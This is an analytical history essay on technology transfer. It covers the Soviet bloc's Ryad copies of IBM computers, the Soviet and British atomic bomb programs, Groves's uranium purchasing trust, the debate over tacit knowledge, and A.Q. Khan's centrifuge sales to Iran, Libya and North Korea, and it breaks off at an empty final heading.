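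Published knowledge could even mislead the Soviet designers. Western articles praised circuit boards with many layers, and the designers of the ES-1050 used boards with twelve. American engineers typically used no more than four for a similar number of components, because each extra layer increased the share of defective boards. The CIA suspected that the Soviet designers had not noticed American enthusiasm for such boards fading. A few conversations with an American production engineer might have kept them from making this mistake.

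Ryad was also expensive. The CIA compared the ES-1030, at about 900,000 roubles, with an IBM model costing about $250,000, and the ES-1050, at 3.5 million roubles, with one costing $1.7 million. At the official exchange rate, the Soviet prices were roughly five and three times IBM's. Official rates are a poor guide to real costs, but Ryad was expensive even compared with other Soviet computers. An ES-1020 would cost an estimated 600,000 roubles, nearly twice the price of a Minsk-32 with about the same computing power.

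Soviet sources said that 300,000 people worked on Ryad across the bloc, when the entire American computer industry employed about 172,000. The CIA found the figure astonishing but expected it to fall sharply once development ended. Dorodnitsyn had estimated development costs at 10 billion roubles, or $13.8 billion at the official rate, compared with about $5 billion for the System/360.

By the CIA's later estimate, the bloc built about 1,700 Ryads in 1971–75, only 10 to 15 per cent of the number its planners had expected. But annual output rose from 10 machines in 1971 to nearly 900 in 1975, including about 700 in the Soviet Union, so the 1973 forecast was a little too pessimistic.

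### Peripherals, software and service

Goodman considered peripherals the weakest part of the system. In 1973 customers could order only about half of the announced types. Disc drives were a particular problem, and most Ryads used either small Bulgarian drives or larger Western ones. Bulgaria may have had West German help setting up production, but it apparently did not acquire the technology for the magnetic heads that read and write data. It bought large numbers of Western heads instead, some of them illegally. Even so, Ryad's peripherals were a great improvement on earlier Soviet equipment, such as card readers that jammed so often they were out of action about half the time.

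Software was easy to obtain but hard to adapt. The bloc took about as long to adapt IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. Hardware differences caused many small faults, and managers struggled to motivate young programmers to do such tedious work. The commands stayed in English, so some operators needed a dictionary to run their computers. Many IBM programs did not suit Soviet institutions or required more memory than a typical Ryad had.

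Customers got little help with any of this. American vendors competed largely on service, but a Soviet computer factory's most important target was the number of processors it built, so its manager had no reason to send engineers to a distant customer. Some repairs that would have taken hours or days in the United States took a year. Goodman cites a Soviet report about an agricultural institute in Uzbekistan whose ES-1020 sat for three years in a room without air conditioning and overheated. The institute's machinery ran for three hours a day instead of the expected fifteen. A CIA memorandum on Soviet computers describes machines that often stood idle for months because nobody on site could program them.

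### Three explanations for the lag

Ryad's difficulties have at least three possible causes: the embargo on chip-making equipment, a lack of manufacturing know-how, and an economy that absorbed new technology badly.

The embargo probably mattered most in the early years. The CIA reported in 1973 that CoCom had made it harder for Moscow to acquire equipment for making integrated circuits, and that Moscow had been unable to buy a complete chip plant. Moscow had less trouble with circuit boards, buying several dozen etching machines, mostly American, and reportedly two whole factories from France. Washington also refused to license two plants for magnetic tape and disc packs, worth nearly $50 million. Shortages of chips and disc equipment then held up Ryad. Soviet chip output increased rapidly after 1973, and the bloc's output of Ryads more than quadrupled between 1973 and 1975, as we would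 expect if chips had been the bottleneck. The Minsk plant's switch from older models at the time may also have contributed.

But Soviet priorities partly caused the chip shortage. The military had first choice of the better chips, and Ryad made up less than a fifth of the value of Soviet computer production in 1975. According to computer-museum.ru's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, the Soviet military also forbade foreign components that had no Soviet equivalent. Polish engineers made their ES-1032 much smaller partly by using memory chips, which Soviet factories were not yet mass-producing.

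A lack of know-how explains some problems that more equipment would not have solved, such as the choice of twelve-layer boards for the ES-1050. It also helps to explain poor quality, since in 1973 Soviet factories were only beginning to adopt standard methods of quality control. They tested parts of a computer with voltmeters and oscilloscopes, while most Western producers used computerised equipment. It is hard to tell how much of this difference in testing came from a lack of skill and how much from a lack of equipment.

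Like the Soviet Union, East Germany had a planned economy and was subject to CoCom's controls, but its ES-1040 was well made and apparently reliable. The East Germans had experienced engineers, better access to Western technology (especially through West Germany) and some Western components. These advantages evidently made up for much of the effect of those constraints, at least when output was about 100 machines a year, but we can't tell from the ES-1040 whether the engineers or the components mattered more.

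The best evidence that the Soviet economy was at fault comes from a factory that had both the equipment and the instructions. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) describes a turnkey plant in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, which stores data in a magnetic film on fine wires. A Japanese company handed the plant over in December 1976 with extensive documentation. The Bucy task force had ranked turnkey factories as the most effective way to transfer technology. The plant could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, under 5 per cent of capacity, apparently because of the low quality of Soviet metals and not because of the Japanese equipment. The Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memories itself in the year it handed over the plant.

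The CIA also blamed secrecy, which led institutes to duplicate each other's work, and the separation of design from manufacturing. Design institutes sometimes gave factories products that the factories didn't have the equipment to make, and that then had to be redesigned. Managers had little incentive to risk missing their quotas by trying anything new.

These causes probably reinforced each other. Major American chip makers attributed much of their success to high-volume production, which lets engineers quickly find the steps that cause the most rejects. Companies in the non-Communist world shipped about 60 million microprocessors (single-chip processors) in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. If the embargo kept output low, it also deprived Soviet engineers of that practice.

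Missing equipment and know-how seem to explain Ryad's late start and poor components better than the Soviet economy does. The economy better explains why many customers got so little out of their machines, and it probably made the production problems worse.

### What the embargo and espionage changed

Estimates of CoCom's overall effect are cautious. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, published in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2025, cites Philip Hanson's judgement that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. It also cites a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, that controls on Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Mountain had an interest in the success of his own controls, and he credited them with only part of the lead.

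Ryad supports the article's view that the Soviet economy limited the use of computers more than CoCom did. It supports the same view about making chips less clearly. The Soviets got many Western chip-making machines, but they often had to buy them piecemeal and illegally, and a smuggled machine is less likely to come with training. They would presumably have made faster progress if they could have ordered a complete chip plant in 1970.

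Espionage weakened the embargo. In 1963 the KGB set up Directorate T to acquire Western technology, and by the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB agents worldwide were assigned to steal it. Western governments learned a great deal about this effort from the Farewell documents, which a Soviet source code-named Farewell provided from inside the directorate. The Pentagon's estimate that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk to 4–6 years came from these documents. In 1982 John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said that about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through the intelligence services. His figure included openly collected information, so it overstates the share that they stole.

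The CIA's 1985 assessment gives similar gaps for individual products, with the United States four to six years ahead in microprocessors and three to five years ahead in memory chips. These figures compare the dates when customers first received each product, and the analysts would have added at least several years if they had counted volume and quality. The Pentagon's estimate may likewise reflect when the Soviets could first make a chip more than when they could make plenty of good ones. It is also hard to know how much of the improvement came from spies, since Soviet factories also imported equipment legally and did their own research.

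Stolen production equipment had one fairly clear effect on Ryad. The CIA reported that illegally acquired presses and test machines for magnetic cores had allowed models developed after 1974 to have more memory. The Soviets already knew how to make cores, so they could use the machines immediately. A stolen IBM computer, by contrast, gave them a design they still had to work out how to manufacture.

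### Did copying cause the lag?

Some critics think that copying itself kept Soviet computing permanently behind. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the scholar Chris Miller argues more generally that by the time Soviet engineers had fully reproduced a Western production plant, the technology had moved on. The CIA made similar predictions about Ryad. In 1973 it expected Soviet industrial practices to freeze the design, although IBM had already introduced a successor, the System/370. In 1980 it estimated that the bloc had been about seven years behind in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s, and it expected the bloc to be using the equivalent of early-1970s Western models in the late 1980s.

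The first two rounds of copying suggest that the Soviet lag behind IBM persisted but did not grow rapidly. IBM's first 360s came out in 1964–65, and series production of Ryad began seven or eight years later, in 1972. The first 370s appeared in 1970–71, and Soviet bloc factories began producing their counterparts, the Ryad-2 models, roughly eight or nine years later, around 1979.

The record of home-grown Soviet designs doesn't suggest that they would have closed the gap. The best of them was probably the BESM-6, a scientific computer of 1965 that shared many features with the British Atlas. Until 1973 its processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other Soviet computer in series production. It was about as fast as the American CDC 3600, but the CDC 6600 of 1963–64 was already much more powerful. Slow memory and unreliable peripherals also held the BESM-6 back, as they later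 held back Ryad. Goodman reports that the Soviet Union built just over 150 BESM-6s in twelve years.

The Soviet Union was also behind before it started copying IBM. By the early 1960s American companies had stopped making computers with vacuum tubes, but the M-20, which the Soviet military used, had no transistorised version until late 1964. Goodman believed that the military could have had better computers sooner if it had pressed for them, so weak demand was part of the problem. The Soviet Union also lagged in supercomputers, where its designers were not following IBM. The CIA expected no Soviet supercomputer before 1985, nine years after the first American one went on sale.

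Japanese companies also built computers around IBM's architecture, and Goodman considered them the most successful of its imitators. IBM's customers could switch to these computers without rewriting their programs, but the companies had to offer something at least as good to win them over, whereas Soviet customers had to take what the planners gave them.

Ryad gave the Soviet bloc several thousand working computers by 1979, most of them able to share at least some software. By then only the United States made more computer hardware than the Soviet Union, though Goodman thought Soviet factories were producing more machines than the country could properly support. The engineers who spent years adapting IBM's software might have done something better with their time, but the Ural-10 gives little reason to think so.

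## Did secrets or uranium hold back the first followers of the atomic bomb?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and Britain followed in October 1952. Both began by trying to copy the plutonium bomb that the United States had dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet scientists had detailed documents about the bomb, but they had never worked with the people who made it and were short of uranium. Britain had scientists who had helped to make the bomb but had left their papers in America.

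A bomb needs fissile material, either enriched uranium or plutonium, and a country without uranium ore can make neither. The United States made both in the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that General Leslie Groves ran with British and Canadian help. Producing this material took far more money and labour than designing the bombs at the Los Alamos laboratory.

### What Soviet spies supplied

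Soviet intelligence knew about Western research on a bomb by September 1941, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The first sources were probably in Britain, where atomic work had started more than a year before the American program. In an interview for the Nuclear Museum, a historian names John Cairncross, a secret Communist, as one of the most important.

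This intelligence did not speed up the Soviet program much during the war. The physicist Igor Kurchatov, who took charge of the program in late 1942, saw the reports from Britain but could not share them with other scientists. His group also had very little uranium and too few working accelerators for its experiments, according to The New York Review of Books. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), in a summary of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, says Kurchatov got round the secrecy by proposing promising lines of research and suggesting ideas in seminars, after which his colleagues did the work independently. Stalin and his ministers knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project by 1945 but felt no urgency, even as the Americans prepared their first test.

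The most useful documents came from Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who belonged to the British mission at Los Alamos. In June 1945, Fuchs met a courier in Santa Fe and gave him a description and diagram of the bomb that the Americans were about to test (MacKenzie, *Knowing Machines*, 1996). Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, and a few trusted colleagues received the material later that year. They already had their own design, but they thought it safer to copy one that worked.

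By then Hiroshima had changed Stalin's mind, and the bomb had a higher priority than Ryad ever did. Copying still took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. When Khariton requested 70 people for the new design laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because Soviet scientists had to repeat the calculations and experiments. Khariton had a motive to play down the spies' contribution, but the size of his staff suggests that he was largely right about the work. The engineering caused more trouble than the physics. In 1948 the government brought in an experienced mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy because the scientists knew too little about production.

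The documents did help the Soviets decide which approaches to leave out. The Americans had pursued several in parallel because they did not know which would succeed, whereas the Soviets could safely concentrate on plutonium at first. But Fuchs deserves only part of the credit. The US government's Smyth Report disclosed in 1945 that the American project had produced both plutonium and enriched uranium, and the explosions in Japan had shown everyone that a bomb was possible.

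### The attempt to buy up the world's uranium

Groves tried to control the ore as well as the secrets. Before the war uranium had few uses, mainly as a yellow pigment, so hardly anyone had looked for it. In a secret survey called the Murray Hill Area Project, his staff searched tens of thousands of documents for evidence of deposits and collected information on more than fifty countries, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). The United States and Britain then set up the Combined Development Trust in June 1944, with Groves as chairman, to buy uranium and thorium, another metal from which fissile material can be made.

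Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program* reports that between 1944 and 1947 Groves deposited $37.5 million for the Trust in an account exempt from the usual audits. In 1944 the Trust bought about 1,560 tonnes of uranium oxide ore from the Belgian Congo. In 1945 Belgium gave the Trust exclusive rights to the output of the Congo's rich Shinkolobwe mine, and the Brazilian and Dutch governments agreed to deny their supplies to the Soviet Union.

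In December 1945, Groves told the secretary of war that the Trust countries controlled 97 per cent of uranium output from the countries then producing it (*The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, 1945). This figure measures output at the time, although historians often quote it as a share of all known uranium. For the future, Groves gave a much lower figure of 35 per cent, which was the Trust group's share of the large, poor deposits that a country could mine if it ignored the cost. The Soviet Union and Argentina had the rest. Groves wrote that complete control of the world's uranium was impossible, but he thought the Soviet Union could probably not exploit its own ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded."

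Stalin was willing to disregard them. Soviet geologists searched Central Asia, building on decades of prospecting by Soviet scientists and on a radium mine discovered there at the end of the nineteenth century (Mellor 2021, *Soviet uranium boosters*). They found promising deposits, but these would take years to reach with roads and railways. In the meantime, most of the ore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where the Trust could not compete for it. The Nuclear Museum reports that by 1948 Soviet mines were producing enough for industrial-scale work. Stalin also knew something of the Trust's activities, because Donald Maclean, the first secretary at the British embassy in Washington, was a Soviet agent.

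### Groves's forecast of a long monopoly

Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* compares three forecasts Groves made in the autumn of 1945 of how long other countries would need to build an atomic bomb. In September he gave the Soviets three years to master the science and five to ten to solve the industrial problems, depending on how hard they tried. In October he told a House committee that another country would need five to twenty years. In November he told the Senate it would take fifteen to twenty years, and more likely twenty, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy.

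Groves argued in public that Soviet industry was backward and its engineers were poor. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, he grew more confident as American industrialists testified about how difficult the task was. In June 1948, fourteen months before the Soviet test, he wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets would have needed at least a decade to build a bomb even if the United States had sent them complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered. He noted that the drawings for a single plant numbered 12,000. He was claiming, in effect, that codified knowledge is worth little without the industry to use it.

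The ore's effect on Groves's forecasts is harder to judge. He could not mention the Trust in public, so its absence from his speeches is not evidence that it didn't influence him. Gordin thinks Groves's secret knowledge of the ore helps to explain why he expected a longer monopoly on the bomb than most physicists did. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, who knew less about the ore, estimated five years in 1946. But in his own letter Groves treated the ore monopoly as partial and likely to shrink, so it can hardly have been his only reason for predicting fifteen to twenty years. His low opinion of Soviet industry probably mattered at least as much.

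American intelligence made somewhat better predictions from very little evidence. According to the CIA, its predecessor, the Central Intelligence Group, predicted in October 1946 that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Its analysts kept almost the same estimate until the Soviets tested a bomb earlier than predicted.

Gordin argues that Groves was right about the main obstacles. The shortage of uranium, damaged heavy industry and the needs of civilians slowed the Soviets most, and they had been working on the physics since the middle of the war. But Groves wrongly assumed that a ruined country would spend only what it could afford. Stalin could take industrial plant from occupied countries and force his own population to go without.

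### How much time did espionage and ore save?

Historians who estimate how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project, including Holloway, usually say one or two years. The uranium taken from Germany may have saved almost as much. A Soviet search party that included Khariton found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide there in 1945, and Kurchatov reportedly told him later that it had saved about a year. Groves had assumed in his letter that 100 tons was the smallest practicable working stock for an atomic project, so the find was roughly enough to start one. An American intelligence team, the Alsos Mission, was also collecting uranium in Europe.

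We can't add these savings together. Suppose a country needs four years to produce plutonium and three to work out a design, and does both at once. Stealing the design saves no time, because the country still has to wait for the plutonium, but getting ore early brings the test forward. If the design takes longer, the reverse is true. The real case is more complicated because espionage also helped with producing plutonium, but the example shows why a large collection of stolen documents may have saved less time than its contents suggest.

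On this evidence, a lack of uranium held the Soviet Union back more than a lack of secrets, at least until about 1948. The Trust may have delayed the Soviet bomb by a year or more, but nobody knows how much sooner the Soviets would have tested one if they had been able to buy Congolese ore. Nor do we know how long they would have taken with the ore but without spies, because they solved both problems at about the same time.

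### Britain after the McMahon Act

Two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, argued in 1940 that a bomb was feasible, and a British committee spent the next year studying the idea. More than twenty members of a British mission later worked at Los Alamos. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act, then ended the collaboration. But Britain was a partner in the Combined Development Trust, so the Trust's ore purchases were not meant to keep uranium from Britain.

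When the British government started its own bomb project in 1947, it also decided to copy the Nagasaki bomb. MacKenzie recounts that members of the British mission to Los Alamos had left their written records there under an agreement with the Americans, so they compiled a "working manual" from memory. They hoped it would spare them most of the laborious work behind the original bomb. Fuchs was especially helpful because spying for the Soviets had given him an outstanding memory of what Los Alamos had done. Unlike his colleagues, he had also taken written material home.

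The manual was good on principles. The scientists could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked. But they had not taken part in everything at Los Alamos, and none of them knew much about working with plutonium metal. They had to repeat experiments whose numerical results had stayed in America. Even where they felt confident, they ran into practical problems, and they often had to invent assembly techniques, which the women on the production line then practised until they got them right.

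Britain therefore needed far more people than it had planned for. In 1944 officials imagined that a postwar atomic research establishment would need fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 the program employed more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on the weapon. William Penney, who led the project, reluctantly gave up on making an exact copy in September 1950, partly because the British thought it unsafe to take off with a fully assembled bomb. MacKenzie quotes a description of the last year as "a frantic race against time."

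Britain's bomb took five years with experienced people, a year longer than the Soviet bomb took with stolen documents. This does not show that documents are better than people, because Stalin gave his project whatever it needed, while Britain could spend less on producing fissile material and other British organisations resisted releasing skilled staff. It does suggest that experience could not replace resources. The British scientists presumably avoided some mistakes, but we cannot tell how many because their project did not run under Soviet conditions.

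### MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) is the best-known argument that unwritten know-how mattered. MacKenzie and Spinardi claim that designing a bomb depends on this tacit knowledge. If they are right, a rival with every drawing would still have to rediscover much of the craft for itself.

Many Manhattan Project physicists expected the bomb to be easy to design once they had the material. One of them, Eugene Wigner, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought the job would be too simple. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering that the physicists had underestimated.

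MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists. The designers had some of the world's most powerful computers, but they described their programs as approximations that took judgement to use. One said that a newcomer with a suitable physics background took five years to become useful, and others thought full training might take ten. Senior designers reviewed the work of younger ones, so the judgement belonged partly to the group. One designer had tried to set down all of this knowledge in a classified textbook but had given up.

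Very few people had this judgement. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976, and another counted about seventy.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the skill of designing nuclear weapons could be lost. Textbooks and drawings would survive, but if countries stopped designing weapons for perhaps two generations, the last people who knew how would have died without training successors. A later government could build the bomb again, but it would have to reinvent part of it. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this loss "uninvention," and they accept that it would be incomplete, because everyone would still know that a bomb is possible. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) builds on this idea by treating the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a country's whole weapons complex.

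### Programs that succeeded without experienced help

The obvious difficulty for this argument is that several countries built a bomb without help from anyone who had designed one. MacKenzie gives these dates for the first five:

| Country | Development began | First test | Contact with experienced designers | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None existed | No |
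| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | No | No |

Some of France's scientists had worked on fissile material in the Manhattan Project, but none had designed the weapon. The Soviet Union gave China a reactor and much general training, but withheld the prototype bomb it had promised. The two Soviet weapon designers who went to China said so little that their hosts remembered them as "mute monks," but they left behind some shredded papers, which the Chinese managed to read.

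Each of these countries seems to have succeeded in its first test. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this counts against a strong version of their view.

They reply that the followers rebuilt the knowledge themselves instead of receiving it. Every later program whose dates they could establish took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though scientists in the later programs knew from the start that a bomb was possible. China gave Pakistan a proven design, but one American official remarked that having a recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try," and Pakistan reportedly needed several years to master the design.

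I find the dates less convincing than the accounts of what the engineers were doing. A program's length includes the time spent producing fissile material and depends on money and urgency. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this and decline to estimate how long the design work alone would take. If contact with experienced designers were a follower's main need, we would expect Britain to have been faster than France, but both took about five years.

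The interviews have weaknesses too. The designers spoke while governments were considering a complete ban on nuclear tests, and with their jobs at risk, they had an interest in claiming that only experience and testing could keep weapons reliable. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that neither the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban nor the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, denied the role of judgement. But nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated modern weapons, and a simpler weapon may need less skill.

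Tacit knowledge also seems to have mattered less once a country had its first bomb. Of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, three did so faster than the Americans had. They may have learned enough from building the first weapon to build the second, or the hydrogen bomb may depend more on knowledge that people can write down.

An American experiment tested part of the question directly. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory paid three physicists with new doctorates and little nuclear experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources between May 1964 and April 1967. They produced a design, which suggests that newcomers can make substantial progress without a teacher. The design's quality is less clear, because the government removed the specific conclusions about its practicability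 before releasing the summary report. *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) objects that a design on paper is far from a weapon, since the three men never had to produce the fissile material or make any parts.

The experiment therefore left out both the stage that gave Soviet and British engineers the most trouble and the fissile material, which the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) still described as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi do not dispute this. They accept that someone who already had the material and was willing to take short cuts might build a crude weapon fairly quickly, and they call for tighter control of the material as well as attention to the skill.

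## What did A.Q. Khan's customers still lack after buying centrifuges?

Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, which is one way to get the fissile material for a bomb. In the 1970s the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan copied European centrifuge designs and took them home to Pakistan, where he ran an enrichment program. From the late 1980s he and a group of foreign businessmen sold the same technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The three customers bought overlapping packages but got very different results, so comparing them gives some idea of what a buyer still needs after getting the drawings and some machines.

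### What Khan took from the Netherlands

In May 1972 Khan joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a European enrichment consortium. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, recounts that Khan visited the partner's enrichment plant within a week, without official clearance but with his employers' consent. In September 1974, four months after India's nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. Later that year the Dutch partner asked him to translate documents on two more advanced German centrifuges, and he had the documents to himself for 16 days.

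Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. The Dutch authorities already suspected him, but American intelligence officials twice persuaded them not to arrest him so they could keep watching him. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983. He won an appeal two years later because he had never received a proper summons, and the prosecutors dropped the case, partly because they could not obtain the documents he had taken.

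The Pakistani government gave Khan his own laboratory in July 1976. The laboratory first enriched uranium in April 1978, a little over two years after he returned to Pakistan. According to Laufer, Pakistan had made enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by the mid-1980s.

### Designs or suppliers?

The stolen designs were less useful than this timetable suggests. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Montgomery points out that Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan stole it, and that Khan's plans were incomplete and inaccurate. They also didn't explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan had been planning a simpler centrifuge, and switching to Khan's meant changing all its enrichment plans. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its eventual design, compared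 with an average of two for countries that developed simple centrifuges on their own.

The six years are compatible with the first enrichment in 1978, since a laboratory can enrich a little uranium in prototypes before it has a machine it can build in quantity. The comparison with other countries is weaker evidence, because some of them may have had better workshops than Pakistan. We therefore can't assume Pakistan would have finished a simple centrifuge in two years.

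A drawing of a part is only useful to a country that can make the part or find someone who will, and Khan's list of suppliers identified companies that already did. Pakistan lacked expertise and technology, as Nuclear Engineering International notes, and it organised a purchasing network to make up for this. Its agents began buying from Urenco's suppliers in August 1975, four months before Khan returned to Pakistan, and bought much more in the following years.

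The suppliers probably mattered more than the designs. Pakistan had another centrifuge design to fall back on, but its own industry could not easily have replaced the European companies. Their contributions are hard to separate completely, because a buyer has to know what to order. Khan knew some of this after three and a half years around people who built centrifuges, so Pakistan got documents, a person who could partly explain them, and then the hardware.

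Knowing which companies to buy from is a kind of know-how. A list of companies only a few pages long helped Pakistan buy equipment that other governments would have preferred to withhold, partly because export controls in the 1970s had gaps that supplier states later began to close.

### The three customers

By the mid-1980s Khan's laboratory was moving to a newer centrifuge, the P-2, and had leftover parts for the older P-1. Laufer says that Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed, and that Western intelligence services apparently missed his change from importer to exporter. Khan may also have offered Iraq a bomb design and enrichment help in 1990, but the Iraqis seem to have suspected a trap.

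| | Iran | Libya | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main deliveries** | Drawings and sample machines in the late 1980s; parts for about 500 P-1s by the mid-1990s; some P-2 parts | 20 P-1s and parts for 200 more from 1997; two P-2s in 2000; many P-2 parts from 2002 | About two dozen centrifuges, with drawings and measuring equipment, around 2000 |
| **Training** | Suspected, in Pakistan | Courses in several countries, but no practice with centrifuges | Unknown |
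| **Results** | First test of a centrifuge based on a new design in 2009; at least ten models by 2023 | A few successful tests of P-1s; no complete cascade by April 2002 | About 2,000 machines apparently running in 2010 |
| **Domestic base** | Large nuclear program, but slow to make its own centrifuge parts | Few scientists and unreliable equipment | Missile industry and plutonium program; probably making its own parts by 2009 |

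Iran was the first major customer. *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005) dates its first centrifuge assistance to 1987, when Iran's relations with Pakistan were briefly warming. A secret agreement from about that time allegedly provided for at least six Iranians to train in Pakistan, and some Iranian scientists may have learned about centrifuges in Khan's own laboratory. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, a 2004 study by the Institute for Science and International Security found that Iran's parts for roughly 500 P-1 centrifuges came from machines that Pakistan had retired.

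Iran's early progress is hard to date. The board of the IAEA, the international agency that inspects nuclear programs, deplored an omission from the supposedly complete history of centrifuge research that Iran had submitted (IAEA 2004). Montgomery says that Iran recognised that the P-1 was poorly designed but could not test a centrifuge with a new design until 2009, about twenty years after the first deliveries. But by 2023, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), Iran had developed at least four generations of centrifuge and enriched thousands of kilograms of nuclear material.

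North Korea probably received the fewest machines. Laufer describes them as old and discarded, though he stresses that little about the transfers is certain. Khan visited the country at least 13 times, sometimes with military staff from his laboratory, while North Korea was helping Pakistan build a missile. The North Koreans could ask questions during these visits, but we don't know whether anyone taught them to run centrifuges. In 2010 Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, visited a modern-looking North Korean plant that appeared to have about 2,000 centrifuges in operation.

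Montgomery credits the North Koreans with making better choices, basing their program on the P-2 rather than the P-1 and moving quickly to making parts at home. Their engineers were also used to demanding work, since the country had been able to help Pakistan with missiles. But North Korea did not become self-sufficient immediately. In April 2003, German authorities intercepted a cargo of tubing bound for the country, apparently for use in centrifuges.

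Libya and North Korea are the closest comparison, because each received about twenty assembled machines within a few years of the other. North Korea seemed to have a working plant about ten years later. Libya gave up six years after its first large delivery, without having enriched any uranium. Nobody outside North Korea knows what it had running after six years, so the difference in speed may be smaller than it looks.

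### What Libya bought

Libya is the best-documented customer because it renounced its weapons program in December 2003 and opened it to inspectors. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) traces the centrifuge work to the early 1980s, when a foreign expert began helping Libyan technicians develop a centrifuge. He left in 1992 without producing one that worked.

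Khan first offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984. The senior official who met him turned the offer down because Libya did not have enough skilled people or industry. A few years later Libya reached an agreement with Khan, under which some drawings and components arrived in January 1991. The Libyans felt that the information was not worth what they had paid. The UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya in 1992, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists told the IAEA that they had received some of that equipment.

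Libya tried again in 1995, and in 1997 it received 20 assembled P-1s and most of the parts for another 200. These machines were used, too. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004) found that at least one casing had been in service in the supplier country until 1987. The Libyans had successfully tested a single machine by October 2000, three years after the delivery, and ran two successful high-speed tests in 2002.

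A useful plant needs many centrifuges connected in a cascade, in which each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next. Libya began installing three small cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines. It had not finished any of them by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons. Libya said it had never put uranium into its centrifuges.

Libya had meanwhile received two sample P-2 centrifuges in September 2000 and then placed a much bigger order, for 5,000 more, which it later raised to 10,000. Each machine has roughly 100 parts, so Khan's network had to supply about a million. These began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002, but Libya never received the rotating parts. It also bought a precision machine workshop through the network in late 2001.

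Estimates of the total price differ. RUSI repeats a story from the memoirs of George Tenet, then director of the CIA. The agency believed Khan had charged Libya $100 million, but when the Americans mentioned this figure, the Libyans replied that they had thought the price was $200 million.

The network also provided training. Libya told the IAEA that foreign experts had taught its staff in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Middle East. The courses covered subjects such as power systems, welding and quality control. On a trip to another African country, Libyan engineers studied a full set of the supporting equipment for the 10,000 centrifuges. But Libya said its staff had received no practical training in assembling or operating a centrifuge. In the Bucy task force's ranking, this purchase falls between processing equipment with know-how and the same equipment without it.

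### The seizure of the BBC China

American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was sending centrifuge technology to Libya, according to Montgomery. They had informants inside the network and followed one shipment of parts from the Malaysian factory that made them. On 4 October 2003 the German ship carrying the parts, the BBC China, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy, where American and Italian officials removed five containers.

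The containers held parts for about 1,000 centrifuges, a tenth of Libya's order. They did not include the rotating parts Libya was missing, so Libya could not have started a centrifuge plant soon even if the shipment had arrived. The seizure's effect was mainly diplomatic. The United States and Britain were already negotiating with Libya over its weapons, and RUSI argues that the shipment let them prove how much they knew without exposing their informants. Libya renounced the program two months after the seizure.

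Even a well-informed operation missed one container of P-2 parts, which reached Libya in March 2004. The Libyans reported it themselves. By then the United States had removed the centrifuges and sensitive equipment that Libya had already declared.

### What Libya still lacked

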